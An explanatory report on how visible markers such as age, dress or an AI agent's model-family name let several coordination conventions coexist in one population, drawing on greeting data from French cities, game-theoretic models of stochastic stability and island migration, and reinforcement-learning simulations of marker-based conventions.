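# How visible markers let several conventions coexist in one population

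## What are conventions, markers and sorted interaction?

A convention is a way of doing things that people follow because the people around them follow it, such as driving on the right or using a particular word for bread. Much of the research on conventions is about how a population comes to share one without anyone in charge. A narrower question is how two conventions can persist in the same population.

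Greetings in France are an everyday example. Acquaintances there kiss each other on the cheek, and both people have to know how many kisses to expect. Chapelain, Pimbert and colleagues (2015), in *Can Population-Level Laterality Stem from Social Pressures?*, observed greetings in the streets of ten French cities. In nine of them, at least 96.5% of pairs exchanged two kisses. In Montpellier, however, 71% of pairs exchanged three kisses and 23% exchanged one. The number there varied with age, as 61% of 11- to 18-year-olds kissed once, while 87% of older people kissed three times.

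As a greeting, one kiss works as well as three, but a mismatch causes at least a moment of embarrassment when one person leans in again and the other has already stepped back. If everyone in Montpellier kissed once, or everyone kissed three times, no greeting would go wrong. The rarer custom was still in use when Chapelain and colleagues were there, although people who keep to it seem to be at a disadvantage and one would expect it to die out. However, the researchers spent only two weeks in each city, and one kiss may have been a passing fashion among teenagers. The puzzle is how two customs can survive side by side when everyone would gain by matching everyone else. Age is an obvious possible explanation, because people can see roughly how old someone is before they lean in.

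### The coordination game

In a coordination game, each player does better by matching the other's action than by failing to match it. The simplest version has two players and two actions, A and B. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table shows your payoffs, and your partner's payoffs mirror them.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 1 + δ | 1 |
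| **You play B** | 1 | 1 + δ |

The extra payoff from matching, δ (delta), is always positive. In Montpellier, it would be how much more a smooth greeting is worth than a fumbled one. McElreath, Boyd and Richerson used these payoffs to model how customs become attached to styles of dress and speech in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (2003).

Players who fail to match still receive a payoff of 1. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a teaching script by the modeller Paul Smaldino, explains that the two players have already decided to cooperate and only need to settle how, so even a poorly coordinated meeting is worth something to them. The size of this base payoff doesn't affect anyone's best choice. If 10 were added to every payoff, matching would still yield δ more than not matching.

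Suppose everyone plays A. A player who sticks with A earns 1 + δ at every meeting, and one who switches to B earns 1, so nobody has a reason to switch alone, even without enforcement. The same holds if everyone plays B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) calls this kind of outcome a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone ends up worse off.

In a mixed population, let p be the share of your partners who play A. Playing A then earns you 1 + pδ on average, and playing B earns you 1 + (1 − p)δ. If 70% of people play A and δ is 0.5, the A players average 1.35 and the B players 1.15. Every B player would gain 0.2 by switching, and each one who switches makes B a little worse for those who remain. These numbers illustrate the Montpellier problem. The calculation assumes that everybody faces the same mix of partners and treats all partners alike.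 A visible trait such as age can make either assumption false.

### Lewis's definition of convention

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to know how language could rest on convention when the first speakers had no language in which to agree on one. He argued that a convention can form without agreement, as long as a coordination problem keeps recurring and people who have seen it solved one way expect to see it solved that way again.

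Take a population P whose members repeatedly face some situation S. On Lewis's first definition, a regularity R in their behaviour is a convention when three conditions hold in every instance of S:

1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects the others to follow R;
3. everyone prefers to follow R provided the others do, because S is a coordination problem and general conformity to R solves it.

Lewis then tightened this definition to require that the conditions be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. It also requires that another regularity could have done the same job. Conventions are arbitrary in this sense, as the French data illustrate, where people in Rennes and Lille nearly always started with the right cheek and people in Aix-en-Provence with the left. A final change to the definition allows occasional exceptions.

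Philosophers have attacked almost every clause of David Lewis's definition of convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Gilbert objected that some conventions, such as sending a thank-you note after a dinner party, survive although few people still observe them. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, and imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Burge's point seems right to methodologists and to modellers, whose agents often know very little.

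This report uses "convention" more loosely, to mean a way of playing a coordination game that each member of a group follows because the others do. This definition covers people, simulated learners and language models, regardless of what they know about one another.

One feature of Lewis's account that matters for coexistence is that a convention always belongs to some population. Americans can drive on the right and the British on the left without conflict because they seldom share a road. Montpellier's teenagers and adults do share their streets, so it is not yet clear whether they are one population or two.

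A convention can also prescribe different actions under different conditions. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to follow a convention that the original caller rang back while the other person waited. This single convention prescribes two actions, depending on a person's role in the call. The condition could also be a visible trait instead of a role, so "one kiss with a teenager, three with an adult" could be a single convention for the whole of Montpellier.

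### Markers and what they change

A marker is a trait that others can see before an interaction and that does not itself affect payoffs. Age is a marker in the greeting case because a greeting's success depends on the number of kisses, not on the two people's ages.

Markers are useful because people usually can't see a partner's convention in time to act on it. McElreath and colleagues describe a stranger who moves to a new village and cannot guess all its rules. The neighbours can explain some of them, but they hold many norms unconsciously and couldn't list them. The stranger can, however, easily observe their dialect, clothing and cuisine. Smaldino gives the example of an academic conference, where a male economist will probably wear a tie and a male anthropologist almost certainly won't. The tie is a fair clue to the sort of person wearing it, even though it has no function of its own.

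Other authors call markers "tags" or "labels". Bright, Gabriel and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism* (2025), use "tags" for arbitrary labels that initially signal nothing meaningful about their bearers, but on which others can base their behaviour. They also stress that some markers are easier to change than others. Racial markers are relatively easy to see, hard to alter and heritable, whereas a tie can be removed in seconds. A marker is fixed if its bearer cannot change it, and adoptable if an agent can choose or copy it. In software, the name of an AI agent's model family (the developer's line it comes from, such as Qwen or Gemma) can also be a marker. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), point out that this name can reach other agents through system prompts, agent names or message headers.

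A marker can affect coordination through conditional behaviour, which means choosing an action according to the partner's marker. In *The emergence of segregation*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020) give each simulated agent two pairs of probabilities for choosing between two actions, A and B. The agent uses one pair when its partner has the same marker and the other when its partner has a different marker. An agent that ignores markers has the same numbers in both pairs. An agent that uses them might play A nine times in ten with partners who share its marker and B nine times in ten with everyone else. Conditional behaviour makes it possible to distinguish a within-group convention, which members of one group follow with each other, from a between-group convention, which members of different groups follow when they meet.

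A marker can also change whom an agent meets. In sorted interaction, which many authors call assortment or homophily, agents meet partners with their own marker more often than they would by chance. An agent can then use one habit with everybody and still match most of the time, because most of the people it meets have the same habit. This can happen without anyone seeking out their own kind, as when schools group pupils by age or people who speak the same language live in the same neighbourhood, as they often do.

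Shop greetings in Montréal show how strong sorting by place can be. The Office québécois de la langue française's *Langue d'accueil et langue de service dans les commerces du Québec* (2024) reports a survey in which observers posed as customers and noted the first words staff spoke to them. The greeting was in French alone on 91% of visits in the east of the island and 49% in the west. Staff had not yet heard the customer speak, so they could not go by accent and presumably went by the customers they were used to. Across the island, 12% of greetings used both languages, typically "bonjour, hi", which is a sensible hedge when staff cannot yet tell which convention the customer follows. Québec law gives customers a right to service in French, so the case is not pure coordination.

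Conditional behaviour and sorted interaction can produce the same observations. A Montpellier teenager who kisses everyone once, but mostly greets classmates, will look much like one who kisses classmates once and adults three times. Chapelain and colleagues made some of their observations at school entrances in the morning, where teenagers mostly meet teenagers. Their counts of kisses list the ages of the two people separately, so we can't tell from them which kind of teenager Montpellier has. Finding out would require watching teenagers greet adults.

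### How often each group meets its own kind

Two numbers describe how sorted a population is. The first, e, is the share of meetings that ignore markers, so mixing is random when e = 1 and people meet only their own group when e = 0. The second, x, is the share of the population that belongs to the larger group.

In Ozaita and colleagues' model, an agent draws a partner from its own group with probability 1 − e and from the whole population, regardless of markers, with probability e. If the two groups are equal in size, half of the partners drawn from the whole population will also belong to the agent's own group. The agent's chance of meeting a member of its own group is then (1 − e) + e/2, or 1 − e/2, which is 75% when e = 0.5.

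When the groups are unequal, the random draws favour the larger one:

- a member of the larger group meets its own kind with probability 1 − e(1 − x);
- a member of the smaller group meets its own kind with probability 1 − ex.

In a town of 100 people, 80 belong to one group and 20 to the other, and e is again 0.5. Members of the larger group meet their own kind 90% of the time, and members of the smaller group 60% of the time. If each person has one meeting, eight people in each group meet someone from the other (10% of 80 and 40% of 20). Because the smaller group has a quarter as many people, those eight meetings are four times as large a share of its total, although e is the same for everybody.

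McElreath and colleagues distinguish a bias towards people who look like oneself from the ability or freedom to meet them. Either can lower e, so a low e does not necessarily mean that people dislike outsiders.

### Why a marker can be trusted

In pure coordination, people have no reason to fake their markers, which would otherwise be of little use. A teenager in Montpellier who passed for thirty would get three kisses while expecting to give one, and both people would lose δ. Each player does best when the partner predicts correctly, so each gains by displaying an honest marker, even one that anyone could easily copy. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) rejects both the view that costless messages generally lead to efficient outcomes and the view that they are never credible. In pure coordination, such messages can be believed. But an honest marker can still be uninformative. If teenagers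 and adults kissed alike, displaying age honestly would not help anyone predict how many kisses to expect.

The argument fails when people can gain by cheating. Suppose a badge marks people who do favours for other badge-wearers. Someone who wears the badge but does no favours still receives them, and McElreath and colleagues argue that such people will spread until the badge no longer shows who does favours. Lewis describes a milder case, in which a party's nastier guests want to dress like the majority but also want a few people to turn up in the wrong clothes, so that they have someone to sneer at. Those guests would happily mislead a newcomer about the dress code.

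## Why does a population without markers usually settle on one convention?

Without markers, all partners look alike, so players cannot adapt to each partner or seek out people with the same habits. If meetings are also random, everybody faces the same mix of behaviour. The more common action is then the better choice for everyone, including those who currently do something else.

### The disadvantage of the rarer behaviour

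When a share p of people play A, the average payoffs worked out earlier are 1 + δp for A and 1 + δ(1 − p) for B, so A earns δ(2p − 1) more than B. This difference is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the rarer action earns less, and its disadvantage grows as it becomes rarer.

How fast the rarer action disappears depends on how people change their habits. Suppose each action's share grows in proportion to what its users earn, as it might if people tended to copy those who do well. With δ at 0.5 and 55% of people playing A, an A player earns 1.275 and a B player 1.225. A's share rises to only 56% after one round, but the gap in earnings widens as A spreads, and the share reaches 77% after ten rounds and 96% after seventeen. A smaller δ would slow A's spread but not reverse it.

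At an even split, both actions earn 1 + δ/2, but a single switch creates a majority, which then grows. In a finite population, each player gains by switching. Among 100 people with 50 on each side, an A player has 49 potential partners who play A and 50 who play B, and so gains by switching to B. A B player gains by switching to A for the same reason. The first person to switch decides which side becomes the majority.

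Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, gives a more general argument against lasting mixtures. People in this model all consult the same record of what others did in the previous round and treat their partners as anonymous. Suppose some of them permanently play A while others in the same position permanently play B. A must then be the only best choice for the A players, since indifferent people choose at random and would eventually switch. But the B players consult the same record, so A is their best choice too, and they will not stay with B. The argument depends on both the shared record and the anonymity. Conditional behaviour removes the anonymity, and sorted interaction gives each group its own record.

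### Rare mistakes and stochastic stability

A population that has reached a convention would keep it forever if nobody ever made a mistake. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (*Econometrica*, 1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a finite population in which the more successful action spreads each round, but any player may also switch at random. Because these random switches never stop, enough of them will eventually coincide to push the population from one convention to the other.

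In the model from *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players reach a convention without the common knowledge that Lewis required. Each player looks at a random sample of what others did during the last few rounds, chooses the action that would do best against that sample, and occasionally makes a mistake. In a divided population, some players will happen to see mostly A and others mostly B. By chance, they may all choose the same action for the whole period that players remember. Every sample then contains only that action, and only a mistake can bring the other one back. Young (2015) describes the procedure again in a review, *The Evolution of Social Norms*.

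Both models use stochastic stability. Let ε be the probability of a mistake, and let μ(s) be the long-run share of time that the population spends in state s. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) defines s as stochastically stable if μ(s) approaches a positive number as ε approaches zero. When mistakes are very rare, the population spends almost all its time in such states.

Suppose 100 people play a game in which matching on A pays 3, matching on B pays 2 and failing to match pays nothing. If a share p of the population plays A, then playing A earns 3p on average and playing B earns 2(1 − p), and the two are equal when p = 0.4. If everyone plays B, the population will therefore keep playing B until about 40 people play A by mistake in the same round. Moving from A to B would take about 60 mistakes in one round, because B pays more only when fewer than 40% of people play A.

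If each person independently takes the wrong action with probability ε, exactly 40 mistakes are ((1 − ε)/ε)²⁰ times as likely as exactly 60. When ε is 0.1, this factor is about 12 billion billion. It grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so only A is stochastically stable.

In this game, A is also the convention everyone would prefer, but mistakes do not always favour the better convention. *On the Co-existence of Conventions* (Anwar, 2002) gives an example with the payoffs below. The table shows only your own payoff, and the action names are added here.

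| | Partner plays "efficient" | Partner plays "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **You play "efficient"** | 5 | 0 |
| **You play "safe"** | 3 | 4 |

Everyone would be better off if all played the efficient action, but someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to play either action expects 2.5 from the efficient action and 3.5 from the safe one. Game theorists therefore call the efficient action payoff-dominant and the safe one risk-dominant. The efficient action is the better choice only when more than two thirds of the population play it. Among 100 people, 34 mistakes are enough to end the efficient convention, while 67 are needed to establish it, so in the long run the population will nearly always follow the safe convention.

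This result holds under many changes in how people learn. Newton shows that it still holds when some people choose best replies and others imitate, provided each rule favours the same action in a certain technical sense. Newton builds on a theorem that Peski proved in 2010, which covers any fixed network of who meets whom. On every such network, the state in which everyone plays the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable, but on some networks other states may be stochastically stable as well, so the theorem does not rule out coexistence.

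A more serious weakness is the assumption that people make mistakes equally often under both conventions. In the game that pays 3 for A and 2 for B, suppose people err 1% of the time when everyone plays B and 5% when everyone plays A. The 60 mistakes needed to leave A are then more likely than the 40 needed to leave B, so the population would leave A more readily. We would need to know why people deviate before trusting a prediction about which convention wins.

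The case that matters most for coexistence is the one in which both conventions are equally good, as one kiss and three kisses presumably are. Leaving either one then takes about 50 mistakes out of 100. Neither is favored, and over a very long period the population spends half its time at each. But at any given moment it is almost certainly at one or the other, because any majority that emerges from a burst of mistakes quickly grows. The prediction that only one convention will be in use at a time therefore does not depend on which one wins.

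### How long a convention can last

The waiting times in these models can be very long. If 100 people each err a tenth of the time, the population that started at B will wait about 340 trillion rounds on average for the 40 simultaneous mistakes needed to leave it. At one round a day, this is more than 900 billion years. If people err a fifth of the time, the wait falls to about 280,000 rounds, or some 760 years. A group of ten needs only four simultaneous mistakes to leave B, which happen about once in 80 rounds even at the lower error rate.

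A large population will therefore usually keep the convention it happened to reach first, even if another one is stochastically stable. Young accepts that these models do not directly predict how quickly a real group will converge, but they do predict long periods without change and then sudden shifts, because once enough people have switched, everyone else has a reason to follow. Young's example is foot binding in China, which lasted for centuries and then disappeared almost entirely within a generation. Social pressure and the marriage market also kept that custom in place, so it is not a case of pure coordination. Young adds that in small groups such as villages, a single prominent person can sometimes bring about a new norm, which fits the much shorter waits among ten people.

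### Separate communities

Two conventions can last without markers if something else keeps people from all encountering the same mix of behaviour. The simplest such barrier is separation. If two towns never meet and both conventions work equally well, chance decides which one each town adopts, so the towns will differ half the time. With ten such towns, the chance that all of them adopt the same convention is 1 in 512.

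Young calls this pattern local conformity and global diversity. People within a community behave more alike than they otherwise would, while similar communities can differ for no reason except their history. For example, people in Rennes and Aix-en-Provence start a greeting kiss on different cheeks. Similarly, the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria long had different rail gauges. Each gauge worked well inside its own state, but every train between Sydney and Melbourne required a mechanical switch, according to Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996).

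Different conventions can persist even when communities are not completely separate. Young describes an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli with 24 to 96 people in each trial. In every round, two people saw the same picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned a reward if the names matched and paid a small penalty otherwise. They learned only what their own partners had said. When anyone could meet anyone, one name was dominant by round 10 and had displaced all the others by round 24. (Populations of language models often converge similarly.) When people stood on an invisible ring and met only their four nearest neighbours, a typical run produced five local names, with contested borders between them.

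The players did not know how the network was arranged and could not see who their partners were, so markers cannot explain the five names. But each trial lasted only 25 rounds, so some of the local names might have disappeared in a longer one.

In *Achieving Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems by Stable Local Conventions under Community Networks* (2017), Hu and Leung simulated networks of 10 to 40 communities. Agents chose among five equally good actions and learned from reward and punishment which one worked. At least 90% of all agents generally converged on one action when up to 70% of an agent's links stayed inside its own community, but this almost never happened when 80% or 90% did. Nearly every community then agreed internally, different communities often chose different actions, and the pattern remained stable through 100,000 rounds. Separate conventions can therefore last even when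 10% or 20% of an agent's links go to other communities and agents treat all their partners alike.

### Borders in social space

Two conventions can also border each other in a population that isn't clearly divided into communities. Sugden (1995), in *The Coexistence of Conventions*, places each game at a point in a "social space", which could represent geography or something less literal, such as the formality of an occasion. Players receive only a rough signal of the game's location and choose the best action given that signal. Sugden finds that both conventions can last, each in its own region, if the space is uneven in certain ways, even though one of them is risk-dominant.

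Two conventions can coexist more easily when games are more common in some places than others, because an even spread lets the better convention take over. Suppose games take place along a road, and people play A in the west and B in the east. Matching is again worth 3 on A and 2 on B. A player whose signal points exactly to the border cannot tell which side the partner will place the game on. If games are equally common all along the road, both sides are equally likely, so A is the better choice. Players at the border therefore choose A, which moves the border east. The same thing happens at each new border until nobody plays B.

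The border can stop if games become more common on its eastern side, for example at the edge of a town. A player with a borderline signal should then suspect that the game is actually in the town, where the partner probably plays B. If the chance of meeting an A player there is only 40%, A no longer has an advantage and the border stays where it is. Location partly serves as a marker in this model because people can base their choice on it, although it is a feature of the occasion and not of the partner.

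Whether two conventions can coexist only if interaction is uneven depends partly on what counts as a convention. *What Constitutes a Convention?* (2006) reconsiders Sugden's model and defines conventions by people's actions instead of their expectations. Under that definition, two conventions can coexist even if interaction is uniform across the space, and some of these states also survive a new kind of mutant that the paper introduces as a test. Uneven interaction is therefore a less general requirement than Sugden suggested. This result does not affect the case of random mixing, because even uniform interaction in a social space lets behaviour vary with location.

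### Freedom to move

Ely (2002), in *Local Conventions*, finds that when one convention is better for everyone and players can choose their neighbourhood and their action at the same time, only that convention survives in the long run. Letting people move therefore does not help conventions coexist in this case, even though those who prefer A could live together and leave B to the others.

The payoffs from the table above show how this can happen. Suppose everyone lives in one village and plays the safe action, earning 4 from each meeting. One person moves to an empty village by mistake and plays the efficient action. Anyone who follows and does the same will earn 5, so people leave until the old village is empty. A safe player who moved to an empty village would attract nobody from an efficient village, where people already earn 5 instead of 4. Ely shows that the efficient convention survives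 even when people can change their actions much more often than their homes. The result requires one convention to be better, however. If both give the same payoff, as in greetings, nobody gains by moving to a village with the other custom.

Anwar's model has two islands, and people meet only others on their own island. People can move between islands, but each island has a maximum capacity and a number of "patriots" who never leave. With 200 people, the same payoffs as before, and 50 patriots on each island, neither island can hold more than 150 people. In the long run, 150 people fill one island and play the efficient action, while the 50 patriots on the other play the safe one.

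This division lasts because it takes fewer mistakes to create than to undo. If both islands play the safe action, people are indifferent about where they live, so one island may drift down to its 50 patriots. About 33 mistakes there, two thirds of the island, are then enough to establish the efficient convention. People move in until the island holds 150, and after that it takes about 50 mistakes, a third of the island, to bring the safe convention back. The patriots on the other island could also change to the efficient action, but this would take about 33 more mistakes. Reversing that change would take only about 17, a third of the 50 people there.

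If each island has 80 patriots and can hold at most 120 people, establishing the efficient convention on one island takes about 53 mistakes and destroying it takes about 40, so both islands settle on the safe convention. With these payoffs, the threshold is a maximum of about 133 people per island. Anwar thus finds that the conventions coexist between two extremes. With very little movement, each island behaves like a separate population and the safe convention prevails on both. With no limits on movement, Ely's result applies and the efficient convention takes over on both.

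The island with the tighter limit on newcomers, or with fewer patriots, adopts the efficient convention. Anwar's model produces this difference without an initial period of isolation. An earlier model by Goyal and Janssen needed one, and also let people learn both conventions by giving up some payoff. But Anwar's predictions are about the very long run, and 33 simultaneous mistakes take a long time to occur, so two real islands with different customs may simply have started out differently.

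### Hidden types and costly meetings

In the models so far, people are alike except for where they live. *Social Coordination with Locally Observable Types* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2018) divides the population into two types of people who prefer to meet their own type. Each person chooses an action and a limited number of partners. Everyone can see which action a stranger plays, but they learn the stranger's type only after a first meeting, and meeting someone of the other type carries a penalty.

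If the penalty is small, everyone ends up with the efficient convention. If it is large enough, the only stochastically stable states are those in which all members of one type play the efficient action and all members of the other play the safe one. A 2015 working-paper version explains why. Suppose both types play the same action, and one person switches by mistake and loses touch with former partners. Returning means choosing among strangers whose types are unknown, and with a large penalty the person may prefer not to take the risk. One mistake can therefore be enough to start a change. But if each type has its own action, anyone looking for partners can infer a stranger's type from the stranger's action, so going back is safe.

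People in this model cannot see each other's types, but the convention each person follows comes to reveal them. The convention is not strictly a marker, because following it affects payoffs directly. The result also requires everyone to see what strangers do before choosing partners, which is often impossible in a brief meeting such as a greeting. When the population is large and the penalty high enough, the relative sizes of the two types do not determine which of them gets the better convention.

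Bilancini, Boncinelli and Zucchiatti (2025), in *The Structure of Interaction and Modes of Reasoning Can Shape the Evolution of Conventions*, found that conventions can coexist without limits on movement or a penalty for mixed meetings. Their agents play a stag hunt, in which two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each hunt hare alone. Hunting stag has the highest payoff if both do it and the lowest if only one does, so hunting hare is safer. In some periods agents meet only others in the same place, and in the rest they meet the whole population. "Fine" reasoners can choose a different action for each kind of meeting, while "coarse" reasoners must use one action for both.

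If local meetings are rare enough, the coarse reasoners always hunt hare, because an action that works across the whole population matters most to them. The fine reasoners hunt hare in population-wide meetings but stag in local ones. The two groups live in different places because the fine reasoners don't want to live among hare hunters, and the coarse reasoners, in this version of the game, earn more hunting hare alongside another hare hunter than alongside a stag hunter. If local meetings are frequent enough, everyone lives in one place and hunts stag there.

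## How can a marker let the same people follow several conventions?

A population without markers settles on one convention because everyone treats all partners alike. If people can see a marker and adjust their behaviour to it, they have a separate coordination problem for each kind of pair. The behaviour that is rarer within one kind of pair is still at a disadvantage there, but not necessarily in others.

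Suppose people in Montpellier can tell teenagers from adults at a glance. There are three kinds of greeting: between two teenagers, between two adults, and between a teenager and an adult. A teenager about to greet an adult only needs to know what most adults do with teenagers, not how teenagers greet each other. Each kind of greeting therefore settles on one kiss or three independently of the others, which gives 2³ = 8 possible joint conventions.

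| Two teenagers | Two adults | Teenager and adult | Do the groups differ internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | one | no |
| one | one | three | no |
| three | three | one | no |
| three | three | three | no |
| one | three | one | yes |
| one | three | three | yes |
| three | one | one | yes |
| three | one | three | yes |

The groups greet their own members differently in four of the eight cases, but in all eight everybody matches at every meeting and earns 1 + δ. Two customs can therefore last side by side without lowering anyone's payoff. If a coin toss decided each kind of greeting, the groups would differ in this way half the time, and the whole town would use a single number of kisses only a quarter of the time.

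Rozzi (2021), in *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, proves a version of this count for two groups that prefer different actions. When players can see each other's group for free, their behaviour separates into three independent processes, and the population can settle in exactly eight states. In an earlier model by Neary, players had to use the same action with everybody, and the population could settle in at most three states. In these, everyone played one action, everyone played the other, or each group played its own favourite and never matched the other group.

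### More than two markers

With k markers, there are k kinds of pair whose partners share a marker and k(k − 1)/2 kinds whose partners have different markers, for a total of k(k + 1)/2. If there are two actions, three markers give six kinds of pair and 64 joint conventions, while ten markers give 55 kinds of pair and about 36 quadrillion joint conventions.

No agent has to learn all of these, because each has only one marker and so needs only k habits, one for each marker a partner might have. An agent could use just two habits, one for its own group and one for everyone else, but this would reduce the variety. Each group would treat all outsiders alike, and since any two groups must match, all groups would need the same action for outsiders. That would leave k + 1 separate problems, or four instead of six with three markers.

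Markers also make learning quicker. In a population of 500, an agent that treated every partner as an individual would have to learn about 499 partners. Matlock and Sen (2007), in *Effective Tag Mechanisms for Evolving Coordination*, argue that tags let a software agent reuse what it learned about one partner with others who share the tag. This works only if agents with the same tag behave alike, and at first they may have no reason to.

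In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to gather wood or stone and sell it to a market, which was also a neural network. A sale succeeded only if the market correctly guessed from the seller's 16-digit code which good was on offer. When the codes were unrelated to the sellers' skills, the market learned about 300 sellers individually, and its guesses matched their skills 95% of the time.

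In a second study, the codes were correlated with skill, so most sellers in a group were good at the same task. Sellers with the less common skill increasingly gathered and sold the product they were bad at producing, because the market predicted that their group would sell it. Unlike in a symmetric matching game, one side predicts and the other has skills to consider. But the study shows that a group-wide convention can form even when the learner can tell individuals apart.

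### A model of learning by success and failure

Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020), in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, tested whether simulated agents that start with random habits and learn only from their own payoffs will find one of the eight possible joint conventions. This is the published version of the model introduced earlier, whose agents have separate probabilities for partners with their own marker and for everyone else. Each agent has one of two markers and can't change it.

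McElreath and colleagues assumed that people copy those who do well, which requires knowing how well others do. Reinforcement learning does not require this knowledge, and there is some evidence that people learn this way. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) compared it with several kinds of imitation and with choosing the best reply. Only reinforcement learning reproduced what people had done in experiments. This evidence is indirect because players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can gain by cheating a cooperative partner, which is impossible in pure coordination.

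After each meeting, an agent compares its payoff with its aspiration level, which is the payoff it expects. The difference determines a stimulus s, which is positive if the agent did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022), in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, a later experiment with human players, give the formula:

s = (payoff − aspiration) / (largest gap between the aspiration and any possible payoff)

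The division keeps s between −1 and 1. If p is the probability of the action just taken and l is the learning rate, the agent then changes p as follows:

- if s is positive or zero, the new probability is p + (1 − p)ls;
- if s is negative, the new probability is p + pls.

The agent takes the other action with the remaining probability. After meeting someone with its own marker, an agent changes only its habits for partners with that marker, so it learns separately from each kind of meeting.

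When δ is 0.5, the payoff is 1.5 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5 and shows the new probability of an action that an agent had been choosing half the time.

| Aspiration | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

An agent that expects 0.8 is satisfied with any outcome, so it becomes more likely to repeat whatever it does. If it expects 1.1, a match encourages it strongly and a mismatch discourages it slightly. If it expects 1.4, a match barely satisfies it and a mismatch severely disappoints it.

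### Only moderate expectations produce conventions

In the main simulations, 500 agents took part in 4,000 interactions each, with a learning rate of 0.5 and e = 0.5, so that three quarters of meetings were between agents with the same marker. Ozaita and colleagues averaged the results over 100 simulations and found three regimes:

- **Aspiration of 1 or less:** about half of all meetings ended in a match, as they would by chance. Each agent settled into fixed habits that depended on its own history and had nothing to do with its marker.
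- **Aspiration between 1 and 1 + δ/2 (here 1.25):** nearly all meetings ended in a match. Each marker group adopted one action for its own members, independently of the other group, and the whole population adopted one for meetings between groups.
- **Aspiration between 1 + δ/2 and 1 + δ (here 1.5):** about half of all meetings ended in a match, and agents kept changing their behaviour without settling on anything.

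The upper limit on aspiration is 1.25, halfway between the two payoffs. At that level, the payoff from a match exceeds an agent's aspiration by as much as the payoff from a mismatch falls short of it. Above that level, the shortfall is larger.

Conventions could still last among agents with high aspirations if the agents ever reached them. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, studied the same learning rule for two players. They call a state self-reinforcing if both players always take the same actions and both earn more than they aspire to, because neither has a reason to change. If everyone plays A and aspires to 1.4, everyone earns 1.5 from every meeting, so nobody changes.

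The update rule may explain why agents who start at random do not reach that outcome. One mismatch lowers an agent's probability of playing A from 1 to 0.5, and a match afterwards raises it only to 0.56. With an aspiration of 1.1, the same two meetings take the probability to 0.88 and then 0.94. Agents with low aspirations have a different problem. They are satisfied with a mismatch, so if one always plays A and the other always plays B, neither ever changes.

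These conventions can form without sorted interaction. When Ozaita and colleagues set e to 1, so that agents met at random, those with moderate aspirations still learned to coordinate both within and between groups. When meetings were sorted (e = 0.5) and learning was slower, agents learned to coordinate within their own group first, because they had three times as much practice at it, and with the other group only later. As aspirations approached 1.25, the between-group convention broke down first if meetings were sorted, while both kinds of convention broke down together at e = 1.

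### Slower learning and mixed expectations

Agents with low aspirations matched much more often when they learned slowly, at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the sharp change at an aspiration of 1 became gradual. In the table above, when an agent has an aspiration of 0.8, a mismatch reinforces its action, but a match reinforces it more. A fast learner settles on an action before this difference has much effect, while a slow learner has time to find the action that matches more often. Slow learning did not help agents with high aspirations, who still chose almost at random.

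Aspirations also need to stay roughly where they are. In the preprint's appendix, Ozaita and colleagues let each agent's aspiration move towards its recent payoffs:

new aspiration = (1 − h) × old aspiration + h × payoff

Agents in a well-coordinated population earn about 1.5 per meeting, so under this rule their aspirations move towards 1.5, which is outside the range in which agents can learn a convention. This does no harm if h is below about 0.005, presumably because agents have firm habits by the time their aspirations get that high. With larger values of h, coordination often broke down, and when h was about 0.5, agents behaved randomly.

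Real populations probably contain people with different expectations, so Ozaita and colleagues mixed agents with an aspiration of 1.1, who can learn conventions, with agents at 0.8 or 1.5, who did not learn them on their own. When the agents at 1.1 made up three quarters of the population, both the within-group and the between-group conventions survived, but agents sometimes broke them. When they made up half, the between-group convention disappeared and the within-group conventions survived only partly. When they made up a quarter, both kinds of convention were very weak or absent. If there were enough agents at 1.1, those at 1.5 drifted towards their conventions.

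The simulations also confirm that the three problems are largely independent. In one variation, two separate populations of 250 agents developed their own conventions. Both within-group conventions matched across the populations in 20% of simulations, and the between-group convention matched in 45%, compared with the 25% and 50% we would expect if coin tosses decided all three conventions. When agents moved between the populations often enough, both populations adopted the same set of conventions every time, but the two marker groups could still behave differently from each other.

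In this model, how often markers matter depends on how common moderate aspirations are. The 2020 paper describes the range of suitable parameters as wide, while Ozaita and colleagues called it somewhat restricted two years later. The later description seems fairer, because the range covers only half the distance between the two payoffs and a population can leave it by becoming used to success.

### When one convention pays more

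The marker stopped mattering in this model when one action was better for everyone. Ozaita and colleagues raised the payoff for matching on A to 1.75 and left the payoff for matching on B at 1.5. In a mismatch, the A player received 0.75 and the B player 1. Unless their aspirations were too high, all agents learned to play A with everybody. A match on A gives a stronger stimulus than a match on B for every kind of pair, so all three problems have the same solution.

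A group whose members already play B with each other could keep doing so, because anyone who switched alone would get 0.75 instead of 1.5. In the simulations, agents who start with random habits do not end up playing B within their group. Markers may therefore preserve an inferior convention that a group already has, even if they do not help to create one.

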